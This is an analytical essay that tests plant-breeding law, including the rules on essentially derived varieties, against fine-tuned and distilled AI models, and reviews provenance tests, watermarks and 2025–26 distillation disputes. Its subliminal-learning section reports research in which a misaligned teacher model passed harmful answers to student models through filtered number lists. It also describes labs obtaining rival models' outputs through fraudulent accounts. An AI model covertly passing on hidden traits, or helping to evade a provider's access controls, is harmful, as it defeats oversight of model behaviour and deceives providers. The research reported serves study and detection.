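The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) warned that the AI Act's computation thresholds for classifying models could quickly become a poor guide to risk as fine-tuning, distillation and smaller specialised models improve. The same concern applies to modifications, because an adapter that takes little computation to train can remove safeguards that took a lab months to develop. The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the guidelines also do not specify whether a developer has to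 add up successive modifications. Five rounds of training that each used 10% of the original computation would total half of it, but no single round would reach a third.

The threshold does not appear to have changed since. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, but those concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

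The guidelines do not determine who owns a model or who may sell it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they apply only to the AI Act and are not legally binding. A developer who trains a Llama model on another 6 trillion tokens may become a provider with duties to regulators, but she is still bound by Meta's licence. The hospital that tunes on 1 billion tokens avoids those duties but gains no right to sell its model. A company can also acquire duties without changing any weights. In an example from CERRE, a firm that builds a CV-screening tool on a general chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chatbot a new purpose.

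A legislature could borrow the measure and let developers sell a follow-on model freely once the computation used in their own training exceeded some multiple of the original's. Cursor would probably pass this test, but the hospital would not. The test would favour companies that can afford the most chips and tempt them to run extra training just to pass. A small team that achieved the same improvement with a better method and a hundredth of the computation would still need consent.

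## Distillation

Distillation is the hardest technique to place under the plant rules. A distilled model can answer many questions much as its teacher does, but unlike a fine-tuned model, which contains most of the original, it need not contain any of the teacher's weights. Its developer may never have had access to them.

### Training on a teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the technique its name and its standard mathematics. The three researchers, all at Google, wanted a small model that took little compute to run and performed nearly as well as a large model or the averaged predictions of a group of models.

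Their method uses the probabilities behind a model's answers. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising T gives unlikely tokens a larger share of the probability without changing the ranking of the tokens.

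Suppose a teacher model is completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and only three tokens are possible. Before training, the student model completes it as if the country were Austria.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities at T = 1 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Teacher's probabilities at T = 3 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
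| Student's logits | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Student's probabilities at T = 3 | 42.2% | 15.5% | 42.2% |

The developer measures the gap between teacher and student with the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where p is the teacher's softened distribution and q the student's. At T = 3 this is −(0.665 ln 0.422 + 0.245 ln 0.155 + 0.090 ln 0.422), or about 1.11. It would fall to 0.83 if the student matched the teacher exactly.

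Training reduces this loss by adjusting the student's logits. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, which gives −0.08 for Canberra, −0.03 for Sydney and +0.11 for Vienna. Each logit moves against its slope, so Canberra and Sydney rise and Vienna falls. Training on the correct answer alone would have pushed Sydney down as well. The teacher's probabilities contain the information that Sydney is a much better wrong answer than Vienna.

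If the developer knows the correct answers, she can add them to the loss:

L = T² H(p, q) + λ H(y, q₁)

Here y is the distribution with all its probability on the correct token, q₁ is the student's distribution at T = 1, and λ is usually small. The gradients from the softened targets shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T², and the factor T² makes up for this. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

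Hinton and his co-authors tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise a 3 from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

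### Training on a teacher's text

A closed model's interface usually returns text, with at most the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. The developer therefore writes a large set of questions, collects the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes her student to predict the remaining answers token by token. For each answer the loss is −Σ ln q(yₜ), where q(yₜ) is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's token yₜ, given the question and the tokens before it.

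A single answer of "Canberra" gives the student no information about the probabilities of Sydney or Vienna. If the developer asked the same question 1,000 times at the normal temperature, she would get about 950 Canberras, 47 Sydneys and two Viennas, which would approximate the hidden probabilities. Sampled text can therefore provide some of the same information as the probabilities themselves, but it takes more queries. It also works when the two models divide text into different tokens.

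The student model has almost always had its own basic training before distillation begins. It gets its grammar and much of its general knowledge from that training, and the teacher's answers mostly add skills, such as working through a long calculation or correcting faulty code.

### A teacher that grades the student

A student model trained only on a teacher's good answers gets few examples of how to recover from the mistakes it makes in use. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate answers and the teacher grade them. Agarwal and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, set out a general version for language models in 2023.

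In a common form, the penalty for each token the student writes is ln(q/p), where q is the student's probability for that token and p is the teacher's. In the example, at T = 1, the student gives Vienna a probability of 48.8% and the teacher gives it 0.24%, so the penalty for writing "Vienna" is about 5.3. The penalty for writing "Canberra" is −0.67, which amounts to a small reward. The developer repeats this for every token over many thousands of answers, and the teacher has to be available throughout.

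Few closed models provide the probability of a token that another model chose. But a developer can have a closed teacher model grade the student's whole answer against a list of criteria, then use the grade as a reward in reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude for such grading. A student trained this way may never be trained on a sentence the teacher wrote. It is more like wheat that a breeder enters in a trial that a rival's agronomist has agreed to judge.

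### Breeding, imitation or derivation

The developer does not copy any weights in these methods. The student can differ from the teacher in size and internal structure. In plant terms, the student comes to resemble the teacher's phenotype (the traits that the genes produce) without inheriting its genotype (its genes). There are at least three ways to classify distillation under plant law, with different consequences for selling the student.

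A developer might describe distillation as ordinary breeding. The 1978 Act lets breeders use a protected variety as an "initial source of variation", and she could say she used the teacher model as a source for a model of her own. That description suits a developer who combines programming answers from one model, translations from another and her own data. On this view, she could develop the student model freely and usually sell it.

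The breeders' exemption is hard to apply to distillation because the teacher model contributes no breeding material. Breeders need an exemption because they have to grow and multiply the protected plant, but a customer who reads a model's answers reproduces nothing that resembles seed. The purpose may not fit either, since the exemption covers breeding "other" varieties, while the distillation loss is lowest when the student is indistinguishable from the teacher.

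Distillation could instead resemble independent breeding towards the same visible traits. Suppose a breeder notices that a rival's wheat is short, early and free of rust, and spends ten years selecting her own plants until they have the same traits. She has used none of her rival's material, so she can sell her wheat without relying on any exemption. She would need the owner's permission only if the two varieties could not be clearly distinguished, because Article 14(5)(a)(ii) of the 1991 Act gives the owner control over such a variety wherever it came from.

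Labs can object that a distilled student is not independent. The breeder at the roadside learns what to aim for but has to work out how to achieve it, whereas the teacher's probabilities show which way to move each of the student's logits. The teacher's outputs in effect replace selection, the part of breeding that takes years. Anthropic complains that competitors acquire capabilities this way "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". This is a serious argument for a new right, but it doesn't show that plant law already contains one, because a breeder who matched her rival's wheat in a single season, using only her own plants, would still be free to sell it.

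If the student counted as an essentially derived model, its developer could train it without the consent of the teacher's owner but would need that consent to sell it. The owner could argue that a language model's essential characteristics are its capabilities, that the student has retained them, and that any differences result from the distillation.

This classification is hard to reconcile with the requirement of predominant derivation. Under UPOV's notes, a variety can be predominantly derived from only one initial variety and must keep almost all of that variety's genome. Vicuna's weights came from LLaMA and much of its conversational manner came from ChatGPT, so it could not be predominantly derived from both.

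Distillation also works with many teachers at once. In a speech recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained one student on the averaged predictions of ten models. The ten together correctly identified 61.1% of short sound segments and the student 60.8%, compared with 58.9% for a single model trained in the ordinary way. None of the ten was the student's main source, so if each had had a different owner, none of the owners would have had a claim under UPOV's approach.

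### What the genotype of a model would be

The plant test does not settle which classification is right. Article 14(5)(b) of the 1991 Act refers to essential characteristics that come from the initial variety's "genotype or combination of genotypes", and to apply this to a model, a court would need to know what the model's genotype is.

The most obvious equivalent of a plant's genotype is a model's weights. On that reading, a student model could never be essentially derived from its teacher, however closely it behaved like it, because its abilities would result from its own weights, none of which came from the teacher. The rule would therefore cover fine-tuned models but not distilled ones.

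Hinton and colleagues called it a "conceptual block" to identify a model's knowledge with its parameter values, and preferred to see that knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs. If this mapping is the genotype, a well-distilled student inherits most of it. But a model that someone else trained without ever using the teacher would also have most of it if it happened to give the same answers. A court would therefore need separate proof that the developer had used the teacher.

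The delegates in 1991 had no reason to choose between a test based on traits and one based on genes, because plants inherit traits along with genes. A test that mentions both works well enough for plants. With distillation, however, a model can acquire another model's traits by training on its outputs, without copying its weights.

Treating the weights as the genotype seems the better choice for a statute modelled on plant law. It follows the plant rules, which deal with material passed from one generation to the next, and it avoids giving a lab control over behaviour as such. The Court of Justice refused SAS such control when it held that copyright does not protect what a program does. But a lab would have no claim under the rule against even a very close imitation, unless the student was not clearly distinguishable from the lab's model. A legislature that found this unacceptable would have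 to write a separate rule on outputs, because the plant treaty doesn't contain one.

### Hidden inheritance between related models

Experiments on "subliminal learning" show that a student model sometimes learns things from a teacher's answers that the answers don't visibly contain. The distinction between copied weights and imitated behaviour rests on the assumption that this doesn't happen.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that were correctly formatted lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the training data never mentioned an animal.

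They also tested a more worrying trait, using a teacher that had learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, to give harmful answers on other subjects. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave harmful answers to roughly 10% of innocuous questions, compared with none for the original model and under 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

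The effect depended heavily on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass on the preference. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher did, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any subject, cannot move the student further from the teacher by the measure on which the teacher was trained.

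*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) examines the same dependence with a small network that reads handwritten digits. The teacher has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning, and it learns the digits normally. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher but trains only on the teacher's spare outputs, with random noise in place of pictures, and is then tested on real digits. The design tests whether any ability the student shows comes from information about the digits in the spare outputs or from a common internal coordinate system that the identical starting weights give the two networks. The paper favours the second explanation.

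When a trait passes between related models, similar traits can pass with it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers preferences for 30 different colours and found that the teachers' number lists often raised the student's preference for related colours too.

The signal is also hard to remove by cleaning the data. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) compared students of two teachers with opposite preferences. The teachers' probabilities diverged at only 12% of the tokens in the training data. Training on those tokens alone produced 1.17 times the usual transfer, and leaving them out reduced it to 0.14 times. But when the researchers resampled the data to remove a visible statistical difference between the teachers' numbers, they detected no reduction in transfer.

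These results weaken the view that distillation passes on only visible behaviour. But they matter less to the legal classification than they first appear to, because the effect is strongest when the two models already share an ancestor. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a Llama model on radiology reports, and a start-up trains another copy of the same Llama model on the hospital model's answers. The start-up's model may inherit hidden traits from the hospital's, but it also contains Meta's weights. If the hospital's and start-up's models are both essentially derived from Llama, then under the plant rule only Meta, not the hospital, has a claim over the start-up's model.

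The law has more difficulty when the student and teacher come from unrelated model families, and in that case the experiments do little to support the teacher's owner. The results are consistent with the view that the developer is learning from visible answers. They also make plausible Anthropic's warning that models distilled from Claude without permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards. If a developer collects only programming answers, the student sees few examples of refusing dangerous requests, and a student unrelated to the teacher probably won't learn to refuse from answers that don't show refusals.

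### Teachers and the repeated-use rule

The repeated-use rule probably doesn't apply to on-policy distillation, even though a single training run can query the teacher millions of times.

A producer of hybrid seed must use the parent line again for every batch, but a developer who has finished training a student model can copy its weights without using the teacher again. Her millions of calls to the teacher are part of development, which the breeders' exemption permits.

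The teacher's owner could reply that "production" of a model means training it, and that nobody could train this student again without the teacher. But nobody has to train it again, and the United Kingdom's version of the rule supports this answer because it depends on the nature of the variety itself.

The answer would change if the finished product still relied on the teacher model. For example, a company might sell a cheap student model that passes difficult questions to the teacher, or has the teacher check each answer before the customer sees it.

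A developer who distils every new release is harder to classify. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during a campaign by MiniMax, another Chinese lab, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that works like this depends commercially on its rival, because its next product would be worse without the rival's. But plant law treats each variety separately, and each finished student can be copied without the teacher. A legislature that wanted to restrict this kind of dependence would need an explicit rule.

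### The alleged campaigns

The public argument about distillation concerns Chinese labs and American models. In a February report, Anthropic accused three labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. It said the labs had targeted abilities such as reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. In the same report, Anthropic called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", which labs routinely apply to their own models.

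These counts are weak evidence of how much of a finished model came from Claude. If Moonshot's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 6.8 billion tokens, about 0.03% of a 20-trillion-token training run. A small amount of well-chosen data late in training can have a large effect, so the percentage doesn't measure the data's value. But such a low percentage would make it harder for a lab to prove predominant derivation.

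In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, telling US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude from April to June through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

After Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the White House also accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop it. Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science and technology office, made the accusation on 22 July but did not explain how the government knew, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026). Kratsios praised "legitimate" distillation that makes models smaller and more efficient, but objected to large-scale, covert distillation aimed at taking proprietary technology.

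*Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, had already denied rumours on 21 July that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models, and attributed its performance to original changes in architecture. It also describes a post by Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised Moonshot's open release but accepted that distillation could not account for K3's performance. That concession deserves some weight because Ball works for a competitor.

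Randy Xian, another Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically to Kratsios that because Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes him alongside researchers who called the accusations political and pointed out that nobody owns copyright in a model's outputs.

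Xian's dates leave out Fable 5's first launch on 9 June, five weeks before K3's. Moonshot also wouldn't have had to train K3 from scratch in that time, because a lab can add a rival's answers in the last stage of training. The short interval makes it unlikely that Fable was the main source of such a large model, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution.

On 27 July China's commerce ministry made the same charge against American companies, saying that many had distilled Chinese models during their research and training (AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026)).

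The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September in a joint advisory by the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, describe distillation as the core of their development strategy, and assert that Moonshot used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3.

Some of the warning's details don't fit together well. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. One is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only in September 2025, and most of the others came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain part of this. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so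 training on its answers would not obviously have wronged anyone.

The Chinese commerce ministry responded the next day. It called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Writing in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence.

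In a report published on 10 September, Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of misusing their own users' data (Caixin, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*, 2026). If that is true, Chinese users have a complaint that is independent of Anthropic's rights in Claude. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

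Journalists have since found evidence that does not depend on the American labs or agencies. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters concluded that Chinese organisations were finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic models on the output of leading American ones. This evidence makes it hard to doubt that the practice is common, but it does not establish how much the practice contributed to any particular model.

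### Using outputs and lying to obtain them

The accusations combine several kinds of conduct that a statute would need to separate. A lab may train a model on the answers of a rival's model, break a contract clause that forbids this, or give false information to obtain an account. Only the training resembles anything the breeders' exemption permits.

The company in Lyon that improved a medical model with a rival's answers had opened its account in its own name. If a second company did the same training but opened its accounts under invented names, the two models could be identical, and the owner of the teacher model could lose as many customers to one as to the other. But the second company would also have deceived its supplier, which would be wrong whatever it used the accounts for.

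The plant treaty exempts breeders only from liability for infringing the breeder's right, so a breeder who steals seed is still liable for the theft. A similar AI exemption could override a clause against training competing models without changing the law on fraud. It would do little for the Chinese labs in these disputes, since Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and the exemption would not require it to.

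It would also leave providers some technical defences. The three agencies advise American companies to alter their models' responses subtly when they suspect malicious distillation, and Anthropic is developing ways to make outputs less useful for training. A developer with a legal right to train on the answers could therefore unknowingly receive worse ones, unless the statute also addressed this.

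Lawmakers would still have to decide whether a company that lied to get its data could rely on the exemption when it trained and sold the model. A condition of lawful access would prevent this. The Software Directive contains such a condition, since only a person with a right to use a program can study or decompile it. But if access were lawful only when the customer obeyed all the provider's terms, the provider could defeat the exemption by forbidding training. The condition would therefore have to exclude access gained by theft, intrusion or fraud, while still letting an honest customer use the exemption despite a term that forbids training.

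## How derivation can be proved

A developer who sells a lightly altered copy of a rival's model has a strong reason to hide where it came from. An outsider traced Cursor's Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5 because Kimi's name was visible in the tool's traffic, and the next developer will probably be more careful. A rule on essentially derived models would bind only honest developers if owners couldn't prove derivation, and it would threaten developers who owe them nothing if courts accepted weak evidence.

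Plant breeding has the same problem. Breeders cross and select plants in private and keep their notes confidential, so the owner of an initial variety may see only the finished plant.

### DNA markers and the lettuce threshold

The owner's best evidence is usually a comparison of DNA markers that differ between varieties. In the simplest kind of test, a variety either has a marker or lacks it. The laboratory lists the markers in both varieties and calculates their Jaccard similarity:

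J = markers found in both varieties ÷ markers found in at least one

Suppose a laboratory finds 500 markers in at least one of two lettuce varieties, and 485 of them in both. Their Jaccard similarity is 485/500, or 0.97, which is above the seed industry's threshold of 0.96 for lettuce. According to Seed World, the industry's arbitration rules require a breeder whose variety scores above the threshold to show that he did not predominantly derive it from the other variety. He would normally rely on his breeding records. Below the threshold, the owner of the other variety has to prove the derivation.

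In *Essential Derivation in Lettuce*, Le Buanec, Bruins and colleagues (2003) measured the similarity of lettuces already on the market and looked for a threshold that few pairs exceeded. They proposed 0.96 for butterhead lettuce but nothing for iceberg, because iceberg varieties were too similar. At least 39 of the 351 iceberg pairs scored above 0.97, and the same statistical approach would have put the iceberg threshold at about 0.986. The International Seed Federation (2013) nevertheless reports a 2004 threshold of 0.96 for all three types of lettuce in the study. Iceberg breeders are therefore more likely than butterhead breeders to have to defend a variety they bred independently.

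Measurement error can also change the result. For greenhouse lettuces that scored around 0.97, the study gives error margins of roughly 0.012 to 0.016, so a repeat test could put the same pair on the other side of the threshold.

### Why each crop has its own threshold

Bruins (2010), in *EDV*, explains that the threshold depends on how much genetic variation a species has and how breeders work with it. Ryegrass varieties are mixtures of genetically different plants, and the burden shifts at a Jaccard similarity of only 0.60. For cotton, the federation set no marker threshold and uses pedigree instead. It treats a variety as suspect if the evidence suggests two or more backcrosses, or if more than 87.5% of its parentage comes from the initial variety. (Two backcrosses leave an expected 87.5%.)

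The similarity threshold also depends on the markers. With an older type of marker, the burden of proof for maize shifted at 82% similarity, and 90% was a strong indication of predominant derivation. A newer type made the same maize lines look more alike, so the International Seed Federation's *ISF Guidelines for Handling Disputes on Essential Derivation of Maize Lines* (2014) raised the two figures to 91% and 95%. A similarity score therefore means little unless everyone knows how the laboratory measured it.

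### What a high score leaves open

A high score is evidence of close kinship, which can have an innocent explanation. Members of the lettuce working group volunteered the pedigrees of some of the closest pairs, and none was a case of essential derivation. The varieties were sisters that breeders had selected separately from the same cross. UPOV also describes convergent breeding, in which breeders working independently from a common pool of plants select for the same traits and produce varieties with similar genomes.

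Courts also have to trust the measurement. In the Dutch dispute over Blancanieves, Danziger's tests gave similarities of 0.944 and 0.937 between Blancanieves and Million Stars, while Astée's test gave 0.822. Flower and fruit breeders have suggested a general threshold of 0.90 for ornamental plants. Under that threshold, who had the burden of proof would have depended on the choice of laboratory. According to Overdijk, the appeal court found the type of genetic marker used "open to objections" and considered 230 to 260 markers too few to represent the genome.

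Proving a plant's ancestry is not enough to prove derivation in law, which also depends on the plant's essential characteristics. Nadorcott's owner lost its case over the Tang Gold mandarin, although nobody disputed that Tang Gold came from irradiated Nadorcott budwood. Dreyfus' *Is Tang Gold an essentially derived variety of Nadorcott?* (2026) concludes from the case that neither genetic nor visible similarity is enough by itself.

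Shifting the burden of proof is a reasonable response to this uncertainty, because the later breeder knows how he made his variety and the owner doesn't. Israel's statute already does this. But the threshold for shifting it has to be high. Euroseeds' *Concept of essentially derived variety (EDV)* (2024) supports shifting the burden but warns that a low threshold would force innocent breeders to defend themselves in court. They could still win, but the time and expense might make them reluctant to use competitors' varieties at all, which would limit the breeders' exemption in practice.

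### Comparing two sets of weights

The closest equivalent to a DNA test for models is a comparison of weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) looks for traces of the random numbers that training started from.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which are small calculations with their own rows of weights. The units in two models usually line up only if the models share a starting point, which is also why unrelated models are hard to merge.

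The researchers measure how closely the two models match, unit by unit. They then shuffle the units of one model and measure again, many times. If k of T shuffled versions match at least as well as the original order, then

p = (1 + k)/(1 + T)

If none of 99 shuffles gives a better match, p is 1/100, so two unrelated models would produce a result this strong only 1% of the time. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the matched units appear in the same order in both models. It can produce much smaller p-values.

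Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models that shared the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the faster test gave each of these a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of the computer's arithmetic. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2 through training on another 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget. The test still clearly detected Llemma's ancestry, although this much extra training is above the one-third mark at which the European Commission may treat a modified model's developer as a new provider.

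Shared training data does not make false positives more likely in this test. The researchers trained two models on the same public dataset from different random starting points and compared them at four stages of training, using four versions of the test. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, at 0.027, which is about what chance would produce. Sister lettuces, by contrast, can wrongly appear to be derived from one another because their common ancestry shows up in their DNA.

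The exact p-values depend on the models having the same design and on ordinary training, assumptions that a developer trying to hide a model's origin could violate. Zhu and colleagues built a second test with weaker assumptions. Each hidden unit in these models has two sets of incoming weights. The researchers pair up the units of the two models using their responses through one set, then pair them again using the other. If the models are related, the two pairings agree. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but it separated all 69 related model pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. It also works on models of different sizes, and the researchers used it to identify which Llama 3.1 layers Meta had kept when it pruned the model to make a smaller one. The test still detected the relationship after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch.

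Neither test shows who copied whom. Two companies that separately fine-tuned Llama would have related models, although neither took anything from the other. Release dates and a comparison with Llama itself may help.

Neither test is designed to detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues define models with different random starting weights as independent "even if" one learned from the other's outputs. Their second test did link DistilGPT2, a small distilled model, to its teacher GPT-2, but DistilGPT2 had started from some of GPT-2's weights. If a statute treated weights as a model's genotype, the tests would be right to count DistilGPT2 as derived and a model that learned only from another's outputs as independent.

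### Comparing answers when the weights are hidden

An owner who suspects that a closed model was derived from their own can only ask it questions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents what it describes as the first practical test that needs only access to the models' answers.

One test for derivation gives the suspect model and its supposed parent the same short, random prompts and counts how often the first token of their answers matches. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test compares the suspect with a set of control models in the same way. It indicates derivation only if the suspect agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than with every control.

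Suppose the suspect and the supposed parent agree on 300 of 1,000 prompts. If the closest control agrees with the suspect on 220, a standard test for comparing proportions shows that chance would produce a gap this large about once in 40,000 times. If the closest control instead agrees on 280, chance would produce the gap about one time in six, which is too often for the gap to prove derivation.

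The researchers tested two collections totalling more than 600 models, with 3,000 prompts each. They found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the parents they identified were correct. When they tested one named parent instead of searching for any possible parent, nearly all their positive findings were correct. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and most were derived from one of the candidates. An owner who tested hundreds of unrelated products would probably get a larger share of false alarms.

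In the collection of smaller models, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of derived models found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of findings that were correct from 95% to 92%. With more data, the researchers began to detect weaker resemblances that had other causes. For example, two medical models trained separately on similar texts may well give similar answers.

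The choice of control models matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, the share of correct findings fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other. If an expert compared two legal chatbots using only general-purpose models as controls, ordinary legal language could be mistaken for proof of copying. This problem resembles the dispute over laboratories in Blancanieves, but its effect could be much larger.

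Similar traits in plants and similar behaviour in AI models are both unreliable guides to ancestry. In the lettuce study, the correlation between similarity in DNA and similarity in visible traits was only 0.20. Meta made Code Llama from Llama 2, but Zhu and colleagues found that its answers differed more from Llama 2's than the answers of two independently trained models did. Nikolić and colleagues' test is more reliable because it measures similarity against controls, but heavy modification can still hide a real parent, and they did not design the test to catch developers who deliberately disguise a model.

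A student model that imitates its teacher closely might also agree with it unusually often. However, the published error rates come from models that developers had customised from a parent, mostly by fine-tuning, so they don't measure how well the test would detect distillation. A positive result also wouldn't show which technique the developer had used.

Newer work deals with models that have several possible ancestors, such as merged models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to produce a short list of likely ancestors that includes all the true ones with a probability chosen in advance. The list would help an owner find out who else had a claim, but it would not show how much each ancestor had contributed.

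### Watermarked answers

A lab can prepare evidence of distillation in advance by watermarking its model's answers. In one common design, a secret key marks a different set of about half the vocabulary as "green" at each step, and the model slightly favours those tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

A student model trained on enough watermarked text may pick up the watermark's preference for "green" tokens. Suppose the lab examines 1,000 tokens from a suspected student and finds 560 green ones, where it would expect 500. Chance would produce an excess that large about once in 13,000 trials. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues detected training on watermarked answers with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

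That sensitivity helps prove that a developer used the text, but it is nearly useless for proving predominant derivation, because a student model could test positive even if 95% of its training text came from other sources. The watermark may also fade. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier research found that a learned watermark does not reliably survive further fine-tuning. If the teacher model only graded the student's answers, the student would not pick up the watermark in the first place. A lab that publishes its weights can't rely on watermarks at all, since other people control how the model produces text.

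A watermark also can't show how the text reached the student. People post chatbot answers on forums, in code and on sites like ShareGPT, and other developers collect those pages as ordinary training data. A developer could therefore carry traces of a model she had never used. The same goes for a chatbot that introduces itself as ChatGPT, which may simply have read a great many ChatGPT conversations. (Subliminal learning could leave subtler traces, but mainly between models that already share an ancestor.)

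The provider's account records may be better evidence of distillation than anything in the student model. They show who bought the answers, how many and when, but the provider would still need the student developer's training records to prove how the answers were used.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A public dispute in 2025 shows how these methods can fail to settle an argument. On 30 June, Huawei open-sourced Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter language model. On 4 July, an account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging "extraordinary correlation" between Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

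The paper compared statistical patterns in the models' attention weights, which determine how a model relates words in a text to one another. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese outlet TMTPost, reports a correlation of 0.927. The paper's unnamed author, who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, also pointed to a 2024 copyright notice in Huawei's published code that named Alibaba's Qwen team.

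Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and contained key innovations in its architecture (Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The lab acknowledged using other open-source code in line with the applicable standards (Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). HonestAGI's paper later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy.

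A correlation as high as 0.927 is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models of similar design score as high. For lettuce, the federation at least measured dozens of varieties before choosing a threshold. The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which the company more or less admitted, but the code that runs a model is separate from its weights. Huawei also had an interest in denying derivation, and its general statement about innovation does not explain the resemblance.

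No independent re-analysis seems to have settled the matter. Both companies had published their weights, so outside researchers could in principle have run a test like Zhu and colleagues' second one, with unrelated models for comparison. Huawei could have answered more convincingly with dated training records and copies of the model from early in its training, but no rule obliged it to produce either. As with Cursor, the accusation was mainly about honesty, since Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that allowed others to modify it and sell the result.

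### A burden-shifting threshold for models

A threshold could work better for models with available weights than it does for plants. The gap between related and unrelated models in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment was so wide that a legal requirement of a p-value below one in a billion would still have identified every related pair. A legislature would not need to set a separate threshold for each kind of model, because the p-value already allows for chance resemblance.

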